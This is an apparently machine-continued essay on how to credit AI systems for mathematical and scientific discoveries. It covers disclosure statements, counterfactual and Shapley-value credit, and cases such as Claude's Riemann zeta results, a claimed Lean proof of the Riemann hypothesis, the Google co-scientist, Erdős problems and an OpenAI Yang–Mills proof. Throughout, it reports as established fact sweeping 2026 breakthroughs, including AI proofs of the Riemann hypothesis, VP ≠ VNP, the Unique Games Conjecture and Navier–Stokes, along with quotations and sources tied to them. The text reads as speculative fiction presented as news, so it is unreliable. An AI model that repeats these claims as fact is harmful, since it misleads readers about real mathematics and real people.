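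De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He had received 33 replies when he published his results. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, and some refused to name the model they had used. One said that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. A few of the replies were AI-generated.

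By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta. The closest figure in De Bie's count is 40 per cent, including minor uses. The difference could be because more mathematicians were using AI, because more were disclosing it, or because De Bie covered only two fields. In the postcard experiments by Draxler and colleagues, far more people named the AI when the form offered it as an option. Disclosure may soon rise in mathematics too, because the publisher Springer told De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

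### What a useful statement contains

Counting statements does not reveal who had the ideas. Some papers on networks from November 2026 illustrate why the wording matters for that question.

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote one of the clearest disclosures of AI's role, for their paper *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between towns. Their algorithm finds one without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. As Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify,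 simplify and clarify the result.

This statement identifies the source of the key ideas, which most disclosures do not. It is also easier to believe than a claim in the authors' favour, because they are giving up credit. But "minimal" is vague, and even a short hint can be a key idea. It would be useful to include the prompts.

The statement in *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is more specific about what the humans contributed. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is. The authors then simplified how the algorithm breaks up the network, replaced one of its subroutines, connected the hardness result to earlier work, and wrote the manuscript themselves.

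*A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026) describes the contributions in order, though they are harder to separate. The authors had proved that a network contains (1 − ε)k trees with certain properties, where ε is a small number, so if k is 100 and ε is 0.1, it contains 90 such trees. They asked GPT-6 Astra whether they could do better. It suggested that all k trees were possible and proposed an approach, and the authors then developed a proof with a substantially different structure. Someone who looked only at the final proof might therefore give the model no credit, although it had suggested what to prove.

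Other statements don't make clear who contributed the key ideas. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says its authors developed the ideas behind its two main theorems "through discussions with" GPT-6 Astra. This could describe a model that proposed everything or one that mostly agreed. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) says two OpenAI models "assisted with the development of some proofs" but doesn't specify which ones.

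De Bie recommends naming the models, the sections or theorems they helped with, and the kind of help they gave. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) comes close. It lists three models and the sections and appendices each worked on. For example, GPT-6 Astra "assisted in refining the algorithm" for part of one theorem, but this does not settle whether the refinement was the model's idea. People who write up a model's ideas often misremember them as their own, and these authors had used the models over about five months. Such lists are more reliable when authors keep them as they work.

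### Whether to require detailed disclosure

William Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences must urgently require detailed disclosures of AI use. He helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50 per cent more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he had to review, at least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot. One of the others got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs were empty. Another team admitted that they had never read their own submission. They had generated the whole paper with language models to see whether it would get past the referees.

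SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer calls the policy so vague that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of those who tried to follow it gave enough detail to help a reviewer.

This is good evidence that a vague rule fails, but weaker evidence that a detailed one would work. People who submit a paper they have not read could also submit a false disclosure statement. A detailed rule would probably help more with honest authors, who might replace "assisted with some proofs" with a more useful description. Kretschmer himself considers disclosure only part of the solution.

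People also disagree about whether to name the model. Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, thinks public statements should normally describe what a tool did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. He would keep the exact version in a separate record when it is technically necessary. It usually is necessary for measuring contributions, because without the model's name and version, nobody can later test whether it could have produced the idea alone.

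### Subtracting what AI can reproduce

Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, has a more radical proposal, which does not depend on authors' honesty. To evaluate a paper as a human contribution, he would subtract every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The authors would get credit for what remains, which could include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from a paper's style, Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper.

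The remainder is a counterfactual contribution. In the example of a result worth 100, of which the model could produce 30 alone, the person's remainder is 70, whoever actually did the other 30. This keeps people from getting credit for what the model could have supplied without them. But as a history of the work, it would wrongly credit the model with steps that a person thought of and carried out. Guo aims to judge merit, so the remainder should not be read as a record of who did what.

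The baseline also changes, so a mathematician's record would shrink with each new model. If next year's model could produce 80 of the 100 alone, the person's remainder would fall from 70 to 20, although the paper has not changed.

Evaluators could avoid this by fixing the baseline at the date of submission, but even a few days can matter. SODA's deadline coincided with the public release of GPT-5.6, so two authors who finished the same lemma a week apart could have faced different baselines. The date the author had the idea would be fairer, but to find it, evaluators would have to rely on the author's records, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

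Reproducing a result after publication is also easier than discovering it, because the published theorem shows what is true and the proof may be online or in the model's training data. Anyone who now asks a model to prove that a network contains all k trees starts with an idea that was missing when the earlier version of *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* was proved. A fair test would need a model that had never seen the paper and a prompt with only what people knew beforehand. It would also need to limit the number of attempts, because a proof that appears once in a thousand runs is not reproducible in the same sense as one that appears every time.

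The result of the subtraction also depends on how evaluators divide a paper into components. Suppose a proof relies on a surprising lemma. A model might prove the lemma in minutes when given the statement, but never produce the statement on its own. Evaluators should then subtract the lemma's proof but not its statement. If they treat the two as one component, the author could lose credit for the key idea.

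Two proofs from 23 November 2026 show how subtraction works when discoveries coincide. Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. As Aaronson explains, the conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to calculate a quantity called the permanent from an n × n table of numbers. Anthropic's proof shows that this number grows at least as fast as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), and OpenAI's gives the weaker bound exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). The timing and the different bounds suggest that OpenAI did not simply copy the published proof. If each company's model counted as a standard tool when judging the other's result, neither would get credit for proving the conjecture, just as Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual contribution of zero to calculus.

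Even news of a rival's progress can help, because it suggests that a problem is within reach. In *AI and Mathematics*, András Juhász (2026) describes complaints that OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after hearing rumours that two mathematicians were making progress. He wants to separate such complaints about competition from the need to attribute ideas properly and to handle carefully those shared in confidence. He also notes that people took each other's ideas long before AI, sometimes through unconscious plagiarism. He compares a person who has forgotten hearing an idea in conversation to a model that has the conversation in its training data, but notes that OpenAI denies this happened with Navier–Stokes.

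His comparison shows another problem with subtraction. A model that learned an idea from a mathematician's work can probably reproduce it, so Guo's method could subtract the idea from that mathematician's own contribution. Evaluators could prevent this by testing only models trained before the mathematician first shared the idea, but someone would have to establish that date.

### Crediting explanation and understanding

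In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. The resulting report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), partly agrees with Guo. It recommends giving less weight to being first to prove a result, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with relatively little work. But it also recommends valuing the expertise that people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with theirs, whereas Guo would subtract the overlap.

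The summit's report and Guo also differ on how much credit explanation deserves. The report counts turning an AI-produced proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution. Guo lists reorganising and expanding an exposition among the strengths of AI tools, so he might subtract much of that work from the human's credit. Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified and clarified a proof that a model had found, so they could get substantial credit or almost none, depending on the rule.

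*Mathematics of the Future* by Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) suggests relying less on papers when hiring and more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, which reveal what a person understands. Hiring committees would then not have to divide up the credit for each paper, though this would not tell readers whose ideas a paper contains.

The summit's report suggests that authorship in larger groups could follow the model of the laboratory sciences, with named roles such as investigation, validation and writing. If a paper does not clearly distinguish the roles, its authors should collectively understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. The report adds that checking by a computer or an AI system does not replace this responsibility.

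Many AI-generated papers would fail that test. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, some with proofs checked in Lean. As of the next day, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in determining which calculations are hard even to approximate. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years but could not read the paper without help from AI. OpenAI can vouch that such a proof is correct, but under the summit's standard nobody could yet sign it as an author. Mathematicians who later work through it in detail might qualify, although they did not think of the proof.

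## Two results on the Riemann zeta function in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic announced two results about the Riemann zeta function. For the first, in August, an employee who was not a mathematician gave Claude almost no guidance. For the second, in November, an expert number theorist worked with Claude for weeks. The two projects also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how much an expert's ideas add.

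Both results began as attempts on the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, called the non-trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the non-trivial zeros all have a real part of 1/2, and so lie on a vertical line called the critical line. The hypothesis matters because each zero adds detail to the pattern of the prime numbers. If every non-trivial zero is on the line, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by not much more than √x. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

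### August: encouragement and 60 subagents

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the first project. Jarred Sumner asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude that each take on part of a job. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

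Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent. It did not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Proving that a higher share of the zeros lie on the line is not a step towards the full hypothesis. As Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explains, even a proof for 100 per cent of the zeros would leave room for exceptions. If √N of the first N zeros were off the line, the share on the line would approach 100 per cent as N grew, but the hypothesis would still be false. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the magazine he saw no path from such methods to the hypothesis. He also said the problem had needed "a new real idea", and that Claude's result seemed to provide one.

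Anthropic counted what the subagents did:

| Subagents | Role |
|---|---|
| 2 | Developed the key mathematical ideas |
| 13 | Contributed ideas to those two |
| 30 | Tried to develop new ideas and failed |
| 13 | Checked the arguments |
| 2 | Helped to write the first version of the paper |

Activity is therefore a poor guide to who contributed ideas, even within a single AI system. The two subagents with the key ideas were about 3 per cent of the total, and half contributed no new idea. Anthropic gives these numbers in a footnote but does not explain how it decided which ideas were key or how it separated the 13 contributors from the 30 that failed.

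The result also depended on several papers by human mathematicians. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed, but they worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh recently found a way to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their work with a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000.

Claude's own step was to put all the zeros into one algebraic object, a quadratic form, in which zeros on the line and zeros off it have opposite signs. It then used only averages to bound the form's rank, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. By the simplest inequality of this kind, if a list of numbers adds up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least 10²/20 = 5 of the numbers are not zero. Anthropic thinks the decisive move was to treat both kinds of zeros together instead of separating them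 first.

Sumner supplied none of this mathematics. He also did not choose the final question, since he had asked about the hypothesis and Claude turned to the share of zeros. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research, not only solve specific problems people give it.

Yet the result might not exist without Sumner. Claude was sceptical at first that it could make progress, and Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped. If the project would have ended after the 650 failures, his instruction to try again made a large counterfactual contribution and counts as a key idea under a literal reading of the definition. But the instruction was also very easy to replace, since anyone could have sent it, as could a program that sent "keep going" once an hour. Anthropic doesn't describe a run without encouragement,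 so we can only guess at its effect.

### November: Alpöge's account of the proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, was one of two colleagues who checked the August result. On 20 November he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a human-readable paper. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two independent checking programs had accepted the whole proof by the next day.

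Alpöge's announcement is the main evidence about who contributed what. He describes the proof as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov limited how many solutions an equation could have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero five times over at each solution, there are at most 20 solutions. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a lower limit for the same degree.

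Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating. The original hypothesis seemed to require differentiating whole numbers, and there is no obvious way to do that. The new proof replaces multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another, and each lift in a chain mimics some multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts if X is a million.

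These chains belong to the hardest part of the argument, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). They help show that certain sums over primes cannot get too large. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed that limit, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Alpöge divides the credit roughly as follows:

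| Credited to | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Himself | Setting out to combine two very different ideas from a toy setting; finding the situation in number theory that is analogous to it |
| Claude | Dozens of striking steps near the end, including the √X; the technical work that turned his vague intuitions into arguments |
| Both | Examining chains of theta lifts; finding the first extra multiplicity; writing the proof in Lean |
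| Earlier work | Stepanov's method; the theorems of André Weil and Pierre Deligne; an argument released by OpenAI |

Credit can be divided even within a single step, such as the chain of theta lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain, but he writes that ideas from the toy setting, which he had chosen, "led us" to consider chains in the first place. Crediting Claude with the whole chain would therefore give it too much credit. Still, the length was more than a technical detail, since Alpöge picked it as the one line that would astonish other mathematicians.

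OpenAI, a rival company, contributed by releasing an argument that Alpöge and Claude built on. Alpöge's timeline opens on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant", which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies as an OpenAI announcement. Alpöge writes that OpenAI had quietly included the argument among its other results, and that he immediately recognised it as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He and Claude later supplied the multiplicity using theta lifts. A log of their conversations would contain OpenAI's contribution only if Alpöge had mentioned it.

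The origin of one important idea is unclear. Alpöge calls one of the two ideas in the toy setting "new and shocking" because it greatly simplified a celebrated earlier theorem. He seems to mean a short proof of results by Weil and Deligne. He writes that he "had" this proof when he realised the hypothesis would fall, which could mean that he found it alone, found it with Claude or got it from Claude. If Claude supplied it, it is wrong to say that the human found the direction and the model did the technical work.

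Alpöge's account is stronger evidence because he wrote it within days of finishing and gives away credit for work on the most famous problem in his field. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and the company benefits from a generous account of Claude's role. Claude also compiled the timeline. Alpöge says he was more or less paraphrasing an AI-written summary for the parts outside his expertise, and he expects to correct some descriptions later.

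Alpöge could also have misremembered which ideas were his. Claude wrote up almost everything, and the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues suggests that this could have led him to credit Claude with some of his own ideas. But he had planned since his student days to work on this problem, so he may have remembered the decisive steps well.

### Whether Claude needed him

Two days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objected to posts claiming that AI alone had solved the problem. As far as he could tell, current AI "could not have done it on its own". He stressed that Alpöge is an exceptionally talented mathematician who guided the work for months, rather than simply typing in a request to solve the hypothesis. He also quoted the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that Alpöge had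 made "all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus also credited the tools Claude relied on, Lean and its library mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more wrote over several years.

Marcus is right that Claude did not do it alone. The amount of guidance Alpöge gave does not show whether Claude could have, because people often give help that turns out to be unnecessary. The best evidence for Marcus comes from August, when Sumner typed in a request very like the one Marcus describes and Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in two sessions. But that was three months earlier, before OpenAI released its argument, and the longer attempt took only a day and a half.

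However, there is also evidence that models could make real progress on where the zeros are, perhaps with little human direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article reporting that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) notes that the October results included one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that no non-trivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the critical line.

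Alpöge's own account also weakens the case that he was indispensable. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, in an area of mathematics where he has little mastery. He adds that he may have built strange and inefficient choices into the argument. If so, some of his guidance may have slowed the model down. But this concerns the later stages and does not show that Claude would have found the starting point without him.

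Confident judgments about what AI cannot do in mathematics have a poor record, too. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz shows that the forecast on the site Metaculus was still about 2035 just before the announcement, and he reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of success within 40 days at 0.05 per cent. These forecasts allowed for human help, so their failure does not prove that a model could have succeeded without it, but it is a reason to discount anyone's intuition about the question, including Marcus's.

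A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is less certain than Marcus. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) says Alpöge may be the best person at getting AI to prove new theorems, but he cannot tell how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power. He first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof in a vast library and takes it off the shelf. When a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and added that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

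The comparison was partly a defence of Alpöge. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had told the *New York Times* that it was outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Persiflage replied that Alpöge was not claiming intellectual credit in the traditional sense, and that throwing the proof away would have been worse. They disagree about what an author should understand, and that question does not depend on what the model could have done alone.

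Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, draws the boldest conclusion, that people will remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in mathematics. This is compatible with much of what Marcus says, because a model could be better than people at most mathematics and still have needed a person to point it towards this proof.

The Shapley value shows how much depends on the disputed point. Suppose Alpöge had no chance of proving the hypothesis without AI, the two were certain to succeed together, and Claude had a chance m of succeeding alone with the same time and computing power. Averaging over both orders of joining gives:

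Alpöge's share = (1 − m) / 2

Claude's share = (1 + m) / 2

Even if Marcus is right and m is zero, this rule gives Alpöge and Claude half the credit each, because neither would have succeeded without the other. If m is 0.6, Alpöge gets 20 per cent and Claude 80 per cent.

It is also too early to be sure which ideas were key. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Marcus takes the proof's length as a sign of brute force and compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess. But five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, so most of the original length was evidently not essential.

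A step that was necessary for finding the first proof may disappear from later ones. The theta lifts have remained in use so far. In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short, human-readable derivation that still uses repeated theta lifts, although it leaves one essential bound unproved.

### Why August and November cannot be compared directly

On the question they both started with, the unguided project failed and the guided one succeeded. It is tempting to conclude that Alpöge's guidance made the difference. But he was not the only thing that changed:

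| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Non-mathematician | Expert number theorist |
| Guidance | A request, then encouragement | Choice of ideas and of the setting |
| Time | A day and a half for the second session | Almost six weeks on the timeline, after months of joint work |
| OpenAI's October argument | Not yet released | Available |
| Model | An unreleased research version of Claude | An unreleased model, possibly a newer one |
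| What they proved | At least 67.2% of zeros are on the line | All of them are |

Any of these differences could explain the outcome. Six weeks of work could have succeeded where a day and a half did not, even with identical models. The projects were also not independent, because Alpöge studied the August result before he and Claude found the proof.

The two successes are also little evidence of how often each way of working succeeds. Anthropic had good reason to announce both, and less reason to announce any failed attempts by experts or beginners. If 50 experts had tried and only one had succeeded, the November proof would be weaker evidence for expert guidance than it seems.

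### Rerunning the work with hints removed

A controlled comparison would keep the problem, model, tools and computing budget the same and change only what the person contributes. Researchers would start with the complete log of Alpöge's work with Claude and mark every message that contains a mathematical hint. Hints would include choices, such as telling the model which of its three suggestions to pursue. The researchers would then run the model again with all the hints, and once more for each hint with only that hint removed.

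Each run would have to restart from just before the missing hint. If the hint were only deleted from the finished log, the model could recover it from later messages. For example, if Alpöge pointed Claude to the analogous situation, their later messages would keep referring to it. Later hints are also a problem, since Alpöge wrote them in response to answers that the model might not give this time. The simplest solution is to set a rule beforehand, for example that the model receives a later hint only if that hint makes sense without the missing one.

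Models do not give the same answer every time, so each version needs many runs. Suppose Claude finds the proof in 12 of 20 runs with all the hints, and in 3 of 20 without the hint about the analogous situation. That hint raises the success rate from 15 to 60 per cent, so its counterfactual contribution is 45 percentage points. If removing another hint lowers the count only from 12 to 11, the difference could easily be chance.

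If two hints lead to the same idea, removing either one alone would make it look worthless, because the other would still lead there. To catch every such case, researchers would need to test all combinations of hints. Ten hints have 1,024 combinations, which would take 20,480 runs at 20 runs each. A more practical design would remove hints one at a time, in a few plausible groups, and all together.

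The version with no hints most directly tests Marcus's claim that current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Claude would receive only the original problem and messages such as "keep going", as it did from Sumner. A single proof would refute the claim. Failure would be less conclusive, because even if Claude failed in all 20 runs, its true chance of success could still be as high as about 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

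OpenAI's argument was a hint from outside the conversation, so it needs its own test. Including its text in some runs but not others would separate the value of the argument from the value of Alpöge's insight that it was a form of Stepanov's method.

Like Guo's proposal to subtract what AI can reproduce, this test needs a model that has not seen the proof. The code and Rubinstein's 265-page working guide to the argument are both public. In August, Claude downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found its result, and with the same access today it would find the proof. Researchers would have to use a copy of the model saved before 20 November and block or filter its internet access. They would also have to avoid telling it that a proof exists, because that alone might overcome the scepticism Claude showed in August.

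Anthropic is the only organisation that could do this properly, because it controls the unreleased models and the logs. Repeating six weeks of work hundreds of times may be too expensive even for Anthropic. Shorter tests could check only whether the model reaches a particular milestone, such as proposing a chain of theta lifts.

The August project would take much less compute to repeat. Twenty reruns at the original length would use about 620 million output tokens. A program could send encouragement in half of them and nothing in the other half, which would show whether "believe in yourself" contributed anything to the 67.2 per cent.

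## Ideas that were already in the literature

An idea can be new to a model's user without being the model's own. It may come from a paper in the training data, or from one the user supplied without noticing how much of the answer it contained. A chat log will show that the model introduced the idea, but not who first had it.

Leaving out the people whose ideas were already in the literature changes everyone else's share too. Suppose a result worth 100 requires a user, a model and a method from an earlier paper, and is worth nothing if any of the three is missing. The Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. If nobody notices that the method came from the paper, the user and the model get 50 each, which is too much.

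### The AI co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a system of language models that divide up the work of generating, assessing and ranking hypotheses. Its best-known test came from José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London, who study how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria.

These elements, known as cf-PICIs, are stretches of DNA that exploit bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which it uses to enter a bacterium. As The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains, cf-PICIs carry genes for heads but not for tails, so it was a mystery how they got into different kinds of bacteria. Penadés's group had discovered that cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter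 many kinds of bacteria.

The group asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's own discovery, according to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*. The team had not published or shared the finding. Their work had taken about ten years, though that included the experiments that confirmed the answer. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution later carried an interview with the researchers by the hosts of Podovirus, another podcast. The Cognitive Revolution's episode description credits the system with proposing the hypothesis "entirely on its own".

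That description omits what the system was given. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the researchers' question, their introduction and their list of references. The material included a paper the group published in 2023 about how these same elements steal phage tails to spread in nature, so the system did not have to come up with the idea that the elements steal tails.

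The 2023 paper contained only part of the answer. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails outside cells. The co-scientist therefore still had to propose that the tails could come from a wider range of phages. It may have done so because it overlooked the apparent restriction that had held the researchers back.

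The question was also a hint, because the system could tell from it that cf-PICIs do spread across species and that how they do so needed explaining. The group's contribution was choosing that question.

Penadés accepted that all the pieces had already been published separately, and credited the system with putting them together. The group's paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, also assesses the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses and reports that some of them opened new lines of research in the laboratory. Those new lines of research are a better argument for the co-scientist's usefulness than the answer that matched the group's own. The group already had that answer, so the system's counterfactual contribution to it was zero, but the other hypotheses may have led to experiments the group would not otherwise have done.

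Google could also test how much the 2023 paper mattered by removing it and any later papers that cite it, using a model trained before it appeared, and asking the same question many times. If the system still proposed the theft of tails, it would deserve credit for much more than a final step.

### Erdős problems that were only listed as open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a great many problems, and it was hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, he intended the list for his own use and thought perhaps nobody else would visit.

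In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. But the model had found the solutions in existing papers. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to check the literature when he typed in one of the problems and got back a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11.

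Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The announcement treated the label as evidence that no solution existed, so it credited GPT-5 with the key ideas of ten earlier papers.

Finding the papers was still useful. Some solutions to Erdős problems are in papers that do not mention Erdős, and Google's Gemini found one in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author had not realised that the remark solved a problem. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who commented on the August zeta result, was stuck on a proof until a model pointed him to a result he could use. In a case like his, the reference can be a key idea, because the new proof would not exist without it. The model deserves credit for connecting the result to the problem, but not for the result itself.

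Terence Tao later started a public list of what AI tools had contributed to Erdős problems. It separates new solutions, partial results, and solutions that a model found in the literature. Between October and early 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved", and Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search. Someone who saw only the total could easily mistake it for the number of problems that AI had solved.

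An entry can also change category. When a model solved problem 728 in January 2026, Tao called it a milestone because the model had worked more or less autonomously and nobody had found the same result in the literature. In most earlier cases, people had later found a published solution. Even for problem 728, people found similar results with similar proofs, and the model had received some feedback after its first attempt.

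At that stage, the solutions that models produced entirely on their own were mostly short and used standard techniques. Harder or more original solutions tended to involve more human help. Counting the autonomous solutions would therefore have been a poor way to judge whether a model could come up with an important new idea.

### The unit distance problem

By May 2026 a model had clearly done more than retrieve existing ideas. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with neighbours one unit apart has 180 such pairs. In a larger grid, making the unit five times the spacing can give more pairs. Most points then have 12 partners instead of four, because a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly five steps away (3² + 4² = 5²).

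With the best choice of unit, a grid of n points has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs of points one unit apart, where c is a constant. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows. An internal OpenAI model disproved mathematicians' long-held assumption that no arrangement could do much better.

Tech Jack Solutions contrasts how this result was checked with what happened in October. Mathematicians from several institutions reviewed the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper. Bloom, who had corrected the earlier announcement, was among those who verified the proof. The exact growth rate is still unknown.

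This result is much harder to explain as retrieval, because the model reached the opposite of what experts believed. A disproof could already have existed, but people who had worked on a famous problem for 80 years would have had to miss it. The model's proof may still have used methods from the literature, as almost any proof does. Models have since gone further, for example by solving the Navier–Stokes problem, so the correction of October 2025 no longer indicates what they can do.

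### The Yang–Mills proof and its missing credits

A result can be new and correct and still fail to credit the work it depends on. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework that physicists use to describe forces such as the one that holds protons together. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that this is one part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. The other part, proving that a "mass gap" exists, was still open at the start of December.

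Five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined the proof and published a positive assessment on 10 November. Two weeks later they described the proof's shortcomings in a statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to formulate stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

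The statement does not name the earlier work, so we can't tell from it how much of the construction was new. The uncredited work could have supplied a few standard techniques or the central idea. But the committee writes that the construction "rests" on that work, which suggests that the omission was more serious than leaving out a courtesy citation.

OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, and a computer confirmed that each step was valid. But Lean can't check where a step came from, so a proof that copies its main argument from a 1980s paper passes just as easily as one with an entirely new argument. The committee's first task doesn't show who had the ideas either. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, which is essential for knowing what OpenAI had proved.

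In other cases the earlier contributors are easier to identify. Anthropic's account of the August zeta result names the papers that Claude combined. For OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, Scientific American reports that the AI used an approach called "forcing", which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. A reader can therefore credit them with the approach and the model with carrying it through to a solution.

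### Searching for prior work

The simplest check is to look for the idea in earlier publications. The final result may be new even though its decisive step is old, so the searcher should list the main steps, restate each one without the paper's own terminology, and look for them separately. In the co-scientist case, a search for the complete mechanism would have found nothing, but a search for "elements that steal phage tails" would have found the 2023 paper.

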